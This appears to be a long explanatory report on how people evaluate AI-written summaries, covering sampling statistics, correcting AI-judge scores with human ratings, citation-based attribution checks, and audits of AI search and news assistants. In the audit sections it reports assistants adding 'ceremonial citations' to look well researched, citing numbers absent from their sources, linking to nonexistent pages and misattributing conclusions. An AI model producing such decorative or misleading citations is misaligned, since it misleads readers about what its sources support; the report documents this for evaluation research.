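These figures assume that the rater judges every sampled claim correctly. Even then, checking 10 of the 20 claims and finding no errors is only weak evidence that the whole summary is accurate, because a summary with three false claims would pass this test 11% of the time.

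Partial annotation works better for comparing systems than for scoring a single summary. If a summary has one false claim in 20, its true score is 0.95, but a rater who judges half the claims will give it either 1.0 or 0.9. Both scores are wrong for that summary, but over many such summaries they average out to 0.95.

Krishna and colleagues warned that partial annotation might not reveal problems in summaries with very few errors. They did not consider this a concern for the systems of the time, which made many errors. Newer systems make fewer, so comparing them requires more claims. Suppose one system makes half as many errors as another, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the error rates are 20% and 10%, they need about 200 claims from each system, treating claims as independent. If the rates are 2% and 1%, they need about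 2,300. At 20 claims per summary, that is 115 summaries from each system, or 230 if raters judge only half the claims in each summary. If every summary covers a different book, judging only half the claims therefore doubles the number of books to read.

### Highlighting the relevant passages

Software could instead shorten the search by highlighting the passages most relevant to each claim. Krishna and colleagues matched 125 clauses from story summaries to the supporting sentences by hand, then tried eight programs on the same task. The best, SuperPAL, ranked the right sentence in its top three 61% of the time.

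They then took 50 clauses from human-written summaries and made them false by swapping names or adding negations. Raters judged these along with 50 unaltered clauses.

| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
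| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Highlights helped raters judge the first few clauses faster, but the advantage faded as raters got to know the story. Even the researchers' own highlights did not improve accuracy, so better software might not have helped. However, raters were already 93% accurate without highlights, and 100 clauses are too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

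The planted errors were also unusually well suited to highlighting, because the passage that had supported each original clause contradicted the altered one. If a summary invents a scene, the source may have no passage that contradicts it.

Of five raters who had used the highlights on real summaries, four found them useful only sometimes. Three of the five said the highlights would not have been enough without reading the whole source, and the other two said they would sometimes have been enough for stories. One rater had started by skimming but decided it was easier to read the whole document first. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling raters to read the whole source first, because relying on highlights could bias their judgments.

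*HighRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019) got better results with highlights on short news articles. Ten people read each of 50 BBC articles and marked up to 30 words they considered important. Other raters saw the article with these words in color, darker where more readers had marked them. They scored whether a summary contained all the important information and whether it contained only important information. These highlights helped raters judge coverage, while Krishna and colleagues' highlights were meant to help them judge faithfulness.

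With highlights, the gap between two systems' coverage scores grew from 1.8 to 5.5 points out of 100. Hardy and colleagues also report better agreement, but the evidence for that is weak. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation divided by the average score. For the better system's coverage, this ratio fell from 0.83 to 0.80, but the average score rose from 41 to 50, which would lower the ratio even if the standard deviation stayed the same. The standard deviation seems to have grown by about a sixth.

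Like reference summaries, such highlights are reusable, but someone has to read the source to make them. The articles in this dataset average about 440 words and take under two minutes each to read. Ten readers of a 90,000-word novel would need about 58 hours in total. They might also disagree about what matters. Even on the news articles, Fleiss' kappa for the marked words was only 0.19.

### More summaries or more raters

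Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between judging more summaries and having more people judge each one. Suppose that quality varies from summary to summary with variance *S*, and that a single rating adds random error with variance *R*. If *k* people rate each of *n* summaries, the variance of a system's average score is

variance = (*S* + *R*/*k*) / *n*

For a budget of *B* ratings, *n* is *B*/*k*, and the variance becomes (*k* × *S* + *R*) / *B*. This is lowest when *k* is 1. If *S* and *R* are equal, 120 summaries with one rating each give half the variance of 40 summaries with three ratings each.

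Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, confirmed this with real ratings. Sixty people rated the coherence and repetitiveness of summaries of 100 news articles, with three ratings per summary. The researchers drew smaller sets of these ratings and compared the system scores they produced with those from the full data. For the same number of ratings, sets with one rating per summary matched the full results at least as well as sets with several, and usually better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, a 2024 study of translation, likewise found that rating *n* documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

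The number of raters also matters. Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good systems in which the same three people rated all the summaries. Standard significance tests found a false difference about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. If one rater likes a system's style, that preference affects their ratings of all 100 of its summaries, and the tests count it as 100 separate pieces of evidence. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting more raters and using a statistical model that accounts for each rater's preferences.

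Steen and Markert's raters did not need the sources, but the advice should also apply to books. A second rater takes as long to read the same book as to read a different one of the same length. However, agreement cannot be measured if each summary has only one rater, so it is worth having two people judge at least a small share of the summaries.

One rating per item may not be enough for more subjective questions. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item in a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted for raters' habits across items. Judgments of whether a comment is toxic depend more on the rater than judgments of whether a novel contains a particular scene, and judgments of coverage are probably somewhere in between.

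A single rater can also judge several systems' summaries of the same source. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on English-to-Japanese translations. Professional translators spent 54 seconds on each segment when they saw three translations of the same text side by side, compared with 78 when they saw one at a time. The average difference between two raters' scores also fell, from 20 to 17 points out of 100. Showing four at a time was slightly slower than showing three. The time savings would be far larger for summaries of books, where reading the source takes most of the time.

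### Choosing what to judge

Some source texts are more useful than others for comparing systems. If every system summarizes an article equally well, judging those summaries doesn't help rank the systems. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, used automatic scores to choose the most informative texts before anyone judged the outputs.

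They tested several selection rules on the *SummEval* ratings, which cover 17 systems and 100 articles. The best rule was to choose articles on which the automatic scores ranked the systems in nearly the same order as they did overall. It needed about 71% as many articles as random selection to reproduce the full human ranking equally well. Choosing articles on which the systems' scores differed most required 83%, and a more elaborate method borrowed from educational testing required 99.5%. These results depend on a good automatic score. In their tests on translation, scores based only on matching strings of text worked no better than random selection.

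Choosing the hardest texts is risky. Difficult translations tended to take people longer to judge, and if researchers measure difficulty by how badly one system does, they put that system at a disadvantage. Any deliberate selection also makes the average score misleading, because the chosen texts no longer represent the whole set.

Researchers can correct for this if they know how likely they were to choose each claim. Suppose an automatic checker flags 100 of 1,000 claims as risky. A rater judges 80 of the flagged claims and finds 32 false, then judges 90 of the 900 unflagged claims and finds 1 false. Each flagged claim in the sample represents 1.25 claims, and each unflagged claim represents 10.

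estimated false claims = 32 × 1.25 + 1 × 10 = 50

The estimated error rate is 5%. The rater found 33 errors in 170 judgments, which would give a rate of 19% without the weights. A random sample of 170 claims would have contained eight or nine errors. But the estimate depends heavily on the few errors found among unflagged claims, and one more would raise it from 5% to 6%. If the rater had judged only flagged claims, nobody would know how many errors the checker had missed.

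### Correcting an automatic score

Automatic scores are cheap enough to use on every summary, but they may be too high or too low. Researchers can estimate how far off they are by having people judge a random sample:

corrected score = average automatic score on all summaries + average of (human score − automatic score) on the sample

Suppose an AI judge gives 500 summaries an average faithfulness score of 0.82. People judge a random 50 of them, and their scores average 0.07 lower than the AI judge's for the same summaries. The corrected average for all 500 is 0.82 − 0.07 = 0.75.

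The precision of this estimate depends on how much the 50 differences vary. If their standard deviation is 0.10, the 95% margin of error for the average of these 500 summaries is about 0.03. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, their average alone would have a margin of about 0.04.

When the automatic score is poor, the differences can vary more than the human scores do, and the correction makes the estimate worse. The solution is to give the automatic score less weight:

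corrected score = *h* + *w* × (*A* − *a*)

Here *h* is the average human score on the sample, *a* is the average automatic score on the same sample, and *A* is the average automatic score on all the summaries. A weight *w* of 1 gives the previous formula, and a weight of 0 removes the automatic score. If *h* is 0.73, *a* is 0.80 and *A* is 0.82, the result is 0.75 with a weight of 1 and 0.74 with a weight of 0.5.

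Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, worked out the best weight and how many human ratings it saves. When automatic scores are available for many more outputs than people judge, their result is equivalent to

share of human ratings saved = ρ² / (1 + γ)

where ρ is the correlation between automatic and human scores for individual summaries. The other quantity, γ, compares the noise in people's ratings with the real variation in quality. It is 0 if raters are perfectly consistent, and 1 if the noise is as large as the real variation. Chaganty and colleagues measured a γ of 1.00 for crowd workers' ratings of the overall language quality of news summaries.

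| Correlation | Saved with perfectly consistent raters | Saved when γ is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 24.5% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 40.5% |

Because the correlation is squared, a weak automatic score saves very little. The automatic scores available in 2018 reduced costs by only 7 to 13% on summarization and question answering. Noisy ratings also limit the savings. Asking workers to edit a summary until it read well, and measuring how much they changed, lowered the noise (γ) to 0.36 but cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15.

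*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) later made the method more general by showing how to calculate valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the quality of the automatic predictions. *PPI++* (2023) automatically adjusts how much weight the predictions get. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions then waste effort but don't bias the result, as long as researchers don't train the predictor on the same human ratings they use for the correction.

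Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated that a study that would need *n* human ratings without an AI judge needs at least *n* × (1 − ρ²) with one, however many summaries the AI judge scores. Suppose *n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. If the AI judge scores 2,000 summaries, the study needs 65 human ratings, and more AI scores can't reduce that below 60. If ρ² were 0.1, the minimum would be 180.

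The AI judge may be more reliable on some kinds of items than on others, so it makes sense for people to check more of the items it handles badly. In Kim's calculations, this saved up to 12.9% of human ratings when ρ² was 0.8 for one group of items and 0.1 for another, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. People can also select which items they use to measure the judge's reliability. *Metric Match* (2026) used the scores of several AI models to choose a representative subset, which reduced the human ratings needed by 32.5% on average.

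Arawjo (2026) concluded from simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a correction is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4, and that an AI judge with ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to use. Arawjo also sets a minimum of 15 human ratings and warns against significance tests on uncorrected AI scores, even when the AI judge agrees closely with people. A judge can agree with people on most summaries and still slightly favor one system's style, and with enough summaries, that bias becomes statistically significant. For the same reason, researchers should estimate the correction separately for each system.

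AI judges are also less useful here when few claims are false. Suppose an AI judge catches 90% of false claims but also wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If half of all claims are false, the squared correlation (ρ²) between its verdicts and the truth is 0.64. If 2% are false, most of the claims it flags are true, and ρ² falls to 0.12. The judge could reduce the number of human ratings needed by up to 64% in the first case and 12% in the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly found that corrected AI judgments had the greatest advantage over human ratings alone when the true rate was near one half.

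Accepting bad outputs is just as harmful as rejecting good ones. *The RAT* (2026) evaluated systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and found that an AI judge often accepted bad outputs. Even a large number of the judge's verdicts could not replace a modest number of human ones.

All of these corrections assume the human scores are correct. If raters miss a kind of error in the 50 summaries they judge, the corrected score for all 500 will be too high. Correcting an average also doesn't show which of the other 450 summaries contain errors. If each summary is of a different novel, someone still has to read 50 novels.

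## What does checking claims against cited passages catch and miss?

If a summary cites a passage for each claim, a rater can check whether each passage supports its claim without reading a whole novel or a hundred papers. Researchers call this kind of support "attribution". A claim can pass this check and still be false, because the cited passage may itself be wrong.

### Judging one claim

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, set out a framework called "attributable to identified sources". Their test is to put "According to the source" in front of a statement and ask whether an ordinary reader would accept the result. Checking a claim this way takes four steps:

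1. Isolate the claim. "The ferry opened in May and carries 300 passengers" contains two.
2. Make it understandable alone. Suppose someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and a system answers, "He was 25 years old." The claim to check is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out.
3. Open the cited passage. Here it gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968.
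4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. Simple arithmetic gives 25, so the support is full.

In the last step, Rashkin and colleagues had raters answer yes or no for each summary as a whole, so one unsupported detail was enough to fail it. Raters also had to fail summaries that were misleadingly worded or lacked important context.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Raters who can see the source tend to fill gaps in the summary without noticing, so Rashkin and colleagues first hid the source and asked whether the summary made sense alone. Rewriting a claim can also change its meaning. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) had a language model rewrite claims to stand alone, and 12% of 300 sampled rewrites had errors such as the wrong person, time or place.

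Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time raters, and five of them judged each summary of a news article. Two raters agreed 89% of the time on whether a summary was attributable to its article (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69). They agreed less on whether a summary made sense on its own (alpha of 0.46). By the end of the study, raters took an average of 264 seconds to judge a summary against a full article. They took 73 seconds to judge a chatbot's answer, usually against a shorter passage, though the answers were also shorter than the summaries.

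A summarizer that copied sentences from the article passed 99% of the time, and one that wrote its own passed 87%. The human-written references passed only 54%. In one of them, the journalist wrote that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league, which was not in the article. The journalist may well have been right, but a rater with only the article could not tell.

### Citation recall and precision

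To score a text with many citations, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Every statement about the world counts, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic". Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to:

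citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

*N* is the number of citations, and *F* is the number that fully support their statement on their own. *P* is the number that partially support their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together and none does so on its own.

Here is an invented report about a ferry:

| Statement | What the cited pages support | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
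| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It opened in May and carries 300 passengers | Page A gives the month, page B the capacity | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It runs on hydrogen | Page C says so, page D is about another ferry | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It cost $40 million, twice its budget | Page E gives the cost but not the budget | No | 0 of 1 |
| It has cut traffic on the coast road | No citation | No | None |

Citation recall is 2 / 4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3 / 5, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two in a single score, F1, which is low if either one is low:

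F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The ferry report has an F1 of 0.55. Using both measures discourages a system from attaching dozens of citations to every sentence, which could raise recall but would lower precision.

Citation recall does not measure coverage, despite its name. A report with only one sentence, correctly cited, would score 100% on both measures no matter what it left out.

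### Audits of search engines and news assistants

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang sent 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines. They hired 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying test. Workers took about four minutes to rate an answer with citations, including scoring its fluency and usefulness. For 250 answers with three raters each, pairs of raters agreed more than 82% of the time on every judgment.

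Average citation recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. YouChat's recall was 11%, while the other three engines averaged 65%. Workers still rated the answers' usefulness at an average of 4.5 out of 5, so they could easily have trusted unsupported statements.

Bing Chat had the highest precision but the lowest usefulness score, while YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest usefulness score. Four systems are too few to establish a general pattern, but Liu, Zhang and Liang plausibly suggest that this happens because copying from a page makes a citation accurate even if the page is off topic. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was largely irrelevant.

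Those search engines are now of historical interest. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, studied newer systems in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). For the study, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity generated the answers in May and June 2025.

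The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, including some that gave no direct sources. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants combined. These figures cannot be compared directly with citation recall, because the journalists rated whole answers rather than individual statements.

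Project teams at each broadcaster rechecked every problem that a journalist had marked as significant. This would have removed false alarms but not caught problems the journalists missed. The EBU gives no figure for agreement between raters.

The journalists caught errors that a reader who never opened the sources would have missed. ChatGPT gave a detailed account of China's exports, but many of its numbers were in neither of the sources it cited. Some links led to pages that did not exist. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, described some references as "ceremonial citations", added to make an answer look well researched. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded from this that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

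The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants may have improved, but the second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. When it released the study, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

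### Deep research reports

Checking every citation in a deep research report is a much bigger job. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, collected 100 reports from each of four systems and paired every claim with each source cited for it. Reports averaged 25 pairs for Perplexity, 78 for Gemini, 109 for OpenAI and 117 for Qwen.

An AI judge found full support for 55% to 71% of the pairs, depending on the system. These figures differ from citation precision as Liu, Zhang and Liang define it, because when two sources each support half of a claim, Fan and colleagues count two cases of partial support, even if together they fully support it. The judge's average support scores differed from those of three experts by 0.29 on a scale two points wide. But Fan and colleagues had adjusted the judge's instructions to match the experts on the same 120 reports, so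 the judge might do worse on new ones.

Many claims in deep research reports have no citation of their own. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such reports, gives the example of a report that says solar cells have reached efficiencies above 45% and cites a source. The next sentence says that layers of different materials explain the increase, with no citation. A reader would assume that the same source covers both. In the reports Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the claims they considered checkable had an explicit citation. The rest relied on citations elsewhere in the report, so a rater who checks only sentences with citations would skip more than a third of these claims.

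Two raters with expertise in the reports' subjects independently checked 100 claims of both kinds. They accepted a claim only if the source clearly and directly contained its main facts. Their kappa was 0.80, which is high, but the final labels include 82 supported claims and only 5 unsupported ones. (The other 13 probably had sources that would not open, for which there was a separate label.) With so few unsupported claims, each disagreement changes kappa a lot. If each rater had rejected 5 of the other 87 claims, kappa would be 0.79 with four rejections in common and 0.58 with three.

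This imbalance also makes software hard to evaluate. The AI checker that Han and colleagues chose for large-scale use matched the human labels on 77% of the claims, while a program that always answered "supported" would have matched 94%. Since only 5 claims were unsupported, at least 15 of the checker's 20 mistakes must have been supported claims that it rejected, possibly because it saw only selected parts of each source. It did better, at 88.5%, on a test that included claims the researchers had deliberately made false.

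### Why narrower citations are faster to check

When a citation points to a whole document, the rater still has to search for the relevant sentence. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) calls document-level attribution "not useful for humans" and instead judges which individual sentences support an answer. A citation to a few words reduces how much the rater has to search and read.

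Guan measured how much time people save by checking claims against cited passages. His summarizer splits each source document into claims, copies the exact words behind each claim, and uses ordinary text matching to find those words in the document. It then groups matching claims from different documents, chooses which groups to include, and writes sentences that link back to the original words. Guan calls this claim-anchored provenance. Every summary sentence links to real source text, but that text may not support the sentence, because the system can misread a source or group claims that differ.

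Three graduate students each judged 255 claims from this system and from each of two others. They did not know which system had produced a claim, and they saw the three systems' claims in a mixed order, so practice could not favor one system. Guan paid them by the hour, so they had no reason to rush. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.68.

| What the citation points to | Average length of cited text | Claims fully supported | Average time per claim | Median time |
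| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A passage | 95 tokens | 68% | 31 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Selected words in the source | 34 tokens | 82% | 14 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Selected words linked to a claim | 22 tokens | 89% | 9 seconds | 8 seconds |

Much of the time saved probably comes from having less to read. At Brysbaert's average reading rate for non-fiction, 95 tokens take about 18 seconds, 34 take about 6 and 22 take about 4. The shorter text would account for about 12 of the 17 seconds saved by citing selected words instead of a passage, and about 2 of the 5 seconds saved by linking those words to claims. Guan notes that the experiment can't separate the benefit of linking citations to claims from the benefit of shorter citations.

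The systems also produced different claims, so raters may have been faster with Guan's system partly because more of its claims were clearly supported. Doubtful claims can take longer to judge. A stricter test would show raters the same claims with citations of different lengths.

For a report with 117 claim-source pairs, these times would add up to about an hour with passages and 18 minutes with Guan's citations. That doesn't include opening web pages, because the raters saw the cited text on screen. They could not open the rest of the source. Krishna and colleagues' highlights saved little time once raters knew the story, but those raters had the whole story to read.

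Hiding the rest of the source makes checking fast, but it also prevents raters from noticing that a quotation is out of context. Rashkin and colleagues showed raters the full article and told them to reject summaries that lacked important context. Guan's raters were told to ignore everything in the article outside the cited passage. A claim could therefore pass Guan's test and fail Rashkin's.

Systems may also cite very short passages less accurately. Guan cites *Are finer citations always better?*, in which Hexuan Wang and colleagues (2026) found that requiring a model to cite individual sentences made its citations worse.

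### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a school asks for a summary of 12 studies of a reading program, along with price lists and teacher surveys. The summary makes three statements, all with accurate citations:

| Statement in the summary | What the cited passage says | What the rater does not see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pupils gained four months of reading progress in one year | The same | Later in the same study, the gain has disappeared a year after the program ended |
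| At its launch, the program cost $40 per pupil | The same | A newer price list says $210 |
| In a survey, 90% of teachers found it easy to use | The same | The publisher chose which teachers to survey |

The summary omits nine other studies that found no benefit. Citation recall and precision are both 100%, but a reader would probably conclude that the program is cheap and works well. Checking the three passages might take a minute or two. Reading all 12 studies would take about five hours if they were of typical length.

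A rater who read the first study in full would notice the selective quotation. To notice the other problems, the rater would need to know how reliable the source is or what other documents say. Han and colleagues therefore rate sources separately, treating academic journals and official statistics as reliable and personal blogs as unreliable. This would catch some bad sources, but a reliable source can still be out of date or one-sided.

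In the EBU's study, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy when asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president. A journalist pointed out that these pages left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office. Perplexity used a satirical column to explain why people dislike Tesla, without saying that it was satire. Even if the column supported every word of the answer, it would be a poor source for a factual question. The EBU also found major accuracy problems, a category that includes outdated information, in a fifth of answers.

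Checking a claim against its cited passage can miss contrary evidence in a document the summary doesn't cite. In one of Guan's examples, several news articles covered a drug recall. A standard language model wrote that the impurity was linked to an outside supplier, and cited a passage in which the company said so. Another article reported that government investigators had traced the contamination to the company's own plant. The summary left this out, and a rater who read only the cited passage would not have found out.

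Such omissions seem to be common. Guan tested systems on 245 sets of news articles from a dataset designed to include conflicting information. The standard model covered both sides of only 18% of the conflicts. A system that cited selected words covered 22%, so precise citations alone made little difference. Guan's own system, which checks for contradictions between claims, covered 61%. A rater would have to search beyond the cited passages to find the conflicts that were left out.

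Checking passages one at a time also doesn't test whether several sources together justify a conclusion. A summary may cite five studies correctly and then say that, taken together, they show a treatment is safe. Readers may act on that conclusion, but no single passage states it, so there may be nothing suitable to cite. Under Liu, Zhang and Liang's rules, the uncited conclusion lowers citation recall even if it is sound. Han and colleagues' source check excludes statements that a report derives from its own content, so it could miss an unsound conclusion.

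Checking cited passages also misses omissions. The EBU's journalists separately judged whether each answer gave enough context and found significant problems in 14%, but they already knew the news stories.

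## How can raters check statements about the whole collection?

Some statements in a summary, such as "most respondents objected" or "no trial reported harm", describe the collection as a whole. Raters can't confirm these statements by checking only the cited passages, because a summary could accurately cite ten objections even if 90% of respondents were in favor. How much a rater has to read depends on the statement.

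| Statement | To confirm it | To refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some respondents objected | Find one objection | Read every response |
| Most respondents objected | Count the objections, or estimate them from a random sample | The same |
| The studies disagree | Find one study on each side | Read every study |
| No trial reported harm | Read every trial | Find one report of harm |

A true statement about the collection can still mislead. "The studies disagree" is true when the studies are evenly split, but also when 49 found a benefit and one small study did not. "No trial reported harm" is true if every trial measured side effects and found none, but also if no trial measured them, so a rater checking this statement should note whether each trial measured harm.

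### Estimating how common a view is

A rater who can't read everything can read a random sample, in which every document has the same chance of being selected. The first 100 search results are not a random sample, and neither are the documents the summary cites.

Suppose a rater reads 100 random responses from a collection of several thousand, and 60 of them object. For a share *p* found in *n* documents, the usual 95% margin of error is

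margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here the margin is 0.096, so the true share probably lies between about 50% and 70%. This range just about supports "most respondents objected", but it is too wide to tell whether "two-thirds objected" is right.

If the collection is much larger than the sample, its size hardly matters. A hundred random responses are about as informative about a collection of 50,000 as about one of 5,000. Halving the margin of error, however, takes four times as many responses, and telling a share of 52% from an even split takes about 2,400 responses. At 50 words each, 100 responses take 21 minutes to read and 2,400 take over eight hours.

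The rater also has to check which total a percentage is based on. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the water sector in England and Wales, asked people which outcome mattered most to them. The question drew 1,616 responses, and another 361 responses explained the answer "other". Of those 361, 19% mentioned nationalization. That is about 69 responses, equivalent to 4% of the number who answered the main question. A summary that reported 19% of respondents wanted nationalization would use the wrong total and treat every mention as support. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, as Computer Weekly notes, so even a correct percentage of respondents is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

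### Rare documents

If none of 100 randomly chosen papers mentions harm, up to about 3% of the collection could still mention it. If a share *p* of all papers mention harm, the chance of drawing 100 that don't is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. For a sample of *n* papers, the upper limit is roughly 3 / *n*. In a collection of 5,000 papers, 3% would be 150 papers, so the sample supports "few papers mention harm" but not "no paper mentions harm".

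Sampling works worst when a single document can change the conclusion, such as the only large trial that found deaths or a notice retracting a key study. The table shows the chance that a random sample from 1,000 documents includes at least one with the decisive fact.

| Documents containing the fact | 100 read | 300 read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |
| 30 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

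To have a 95% chance of finding a single decisive document, the rater would have to read 950 of the 1,000. In this case the required reading grows in proportion to the collection, so with 10,000 documents the rater would have to read 9,500 for the same chance.

A better approach is to read the documents most likely to matter and sample the rest. The water review received 50,114 responses, 96% of them through four campaigns, so a random sample of 100 would have contained only three or four from outside the campaigns. Water companies and regulators were among those who sent long submissions by email or post, and the Commission had policy experts analyze these individually. The 970 responses from one of the campaigns all followed a single template, so reading more of them would have added little. This approach still depends on knowing which documents are likely to matter, and it could miss a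 decisive point in a response from an ordinary member of the public.

### Counting the reviews behind an opinion

Summaries of product reviews often state what customers think. In *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, Malon (2023) points out that earlier human evaluations counted a summary as fully faithful if even one review supported it. By that standard, "customers found the shoes narrow" would count as faithful even if only one customer in a thousand said so.

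Malon instead had people check each statement against every review. The data covered 60 Amazon products with eight reviews each. Three crowd workers judged whether each review mostly implied each sentence of a human-written summary. The majority found support in 627 of the 1,920 sentence-review pairs, so on average about 2.6 of the eight reviews supported each sentence.

That figure may understate how common the opinions were, because many sentences combine several points. Malon told workers that a review praising "clean rooms" does not support a summary that calls the room "clean and bright". Anyone counting the customers who liked the cleanliness should split the sentence first.

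Individual workers matched the majority, which included their own votes, 92% of the time. That means all three workers agreed on about 77% of pairs.

Even a few mistakes can badly distort estimates for rare opinions. Individual workers accepted 6% of the pairs that the majority judged unsupported and rejected 11% of those it judged supported. With those error rates, an opinion found in 60% of reviews would seem to appear in about 56%. An opinion found in 2% would seem to appear in about 8%, mostly because of false matches among the many reviews that don't express it. Checking the apparent matches a second time would remove many of these errors and take little time, because there are few matches to check.

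Malon also proposed an automatic score for a whole summary, which is the average of its sentences' scores. Each sentence's score is the share of reviews that support it, or zero if the sentence repeats an earlier one or is trivial, such as "It is a shoe". Suppose a summary of eight reviews has three sentences. Six reviews support the first, three support the second, and the third repeats the first. The summary's score is (6 + 3 + 0) / (3 × 8), or 0.375.

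Human-written summaries scored 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than randomly chosen review sentences, which scored 0.18 to 0.19. Software that chose sentences to maximize the score reached 0.47. Some of that gain may come from choosing sentences the scorer misjudged, since its balanced accuracy against the human majority was only about 80%. Still, the results suggest that human reference summaries are a poor standard for judging how common opinions are. A person who has read many reviews can't easily remember and count every opinion in them.

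### News reports that conflict

Statements about disagreement raise a different problem because the summary has to report several accounts of the same event. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiverseSumm, a dataset of 245 news stories with ten articles each, to test this.

For each story, a language model wrote questions that many articles answered differently, such as why some people want to slow down AI development. Software extracted the answers from each article and grouped similar ones. People then removed answers that didn't fit the question or had no support in any article. This left an average of 2.5 questions per story and 3.4 groups of answers per question.

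Sixteen crowd workers who had passed three rounds of tests rated summaries by four language models. To judge faithfulness, they checked each sentence against the ten articles. To judge coverage, they checked whether the summary included each answer on the list, which they could do without the articles. Agreement between the workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61 for faithfulness and 0.60 for coverage.

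| Model | Sentences supported by an article | Listed answers covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16K | 98% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 37% |
| LongChat-7B-16K | 92% | 30% |
| Vicuna-7B | 78% | 13% |

These models are long out of date, and GPT-4 received only a few selected sentences from each article, which could explain some of its omissions. But GPT-3.5-Turbo-16K received all ten articles in full and covered about the same share.

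The workers marked a sentence as faithful if at least one article supported it. That rule can't test a statement such as "most outlets blamed the company", whose truth depends on how many articles support it. The coverage score doesn't test proportions either, because a summary gets the same credit for an answer whether it attributes the answer to one outlet or to all of them.

The list of answers also has gaps. In a trial on two stories, the software that Huang and colleagues chose found only 65% of the answers in the articles. People later deleted bad answers but were not asked to add missing ones. The procedure also kept a question only if at least 30% of the articles answered it, so the list might omit a revelation in one article if the others never covered the subject. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) partly addressed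 this by having GPT-4o write ten more questions for each article, making 100 per story. These can cover points that appear in only one article, but they don't show which of those points matter.

### A government tool for public consultations

UK government departments run hundreds of public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built a tool called Consult to analyze them. Software proposes themes for each question, and officials edit the list. A language model then assigns themes to every response, so officials can see how often each theme comes up. In September 2026, the team was still testing Consult on a few live consultations and planned a wider release in 2027, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

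Consult's first live use was a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew over 2,000 responses. According to a UK government press release, officials manually reviewed every response. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) explains that they were checking themes Consult had already assigned. Six officials divided the responses among themselves and corrected the themes on screen, typically taking 23 seconds per response. They left 60% unchanged.

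The evaluation also gave each response an F1 score, which averaged 0.76. F1 combines the share of Consult's themes that the official kept with the share of the official's final themes that Consult had assigned. If Consult assigned themes A and B, and the official kept both and added C, those shares are 100% and 67%, and F1 is 0.8.

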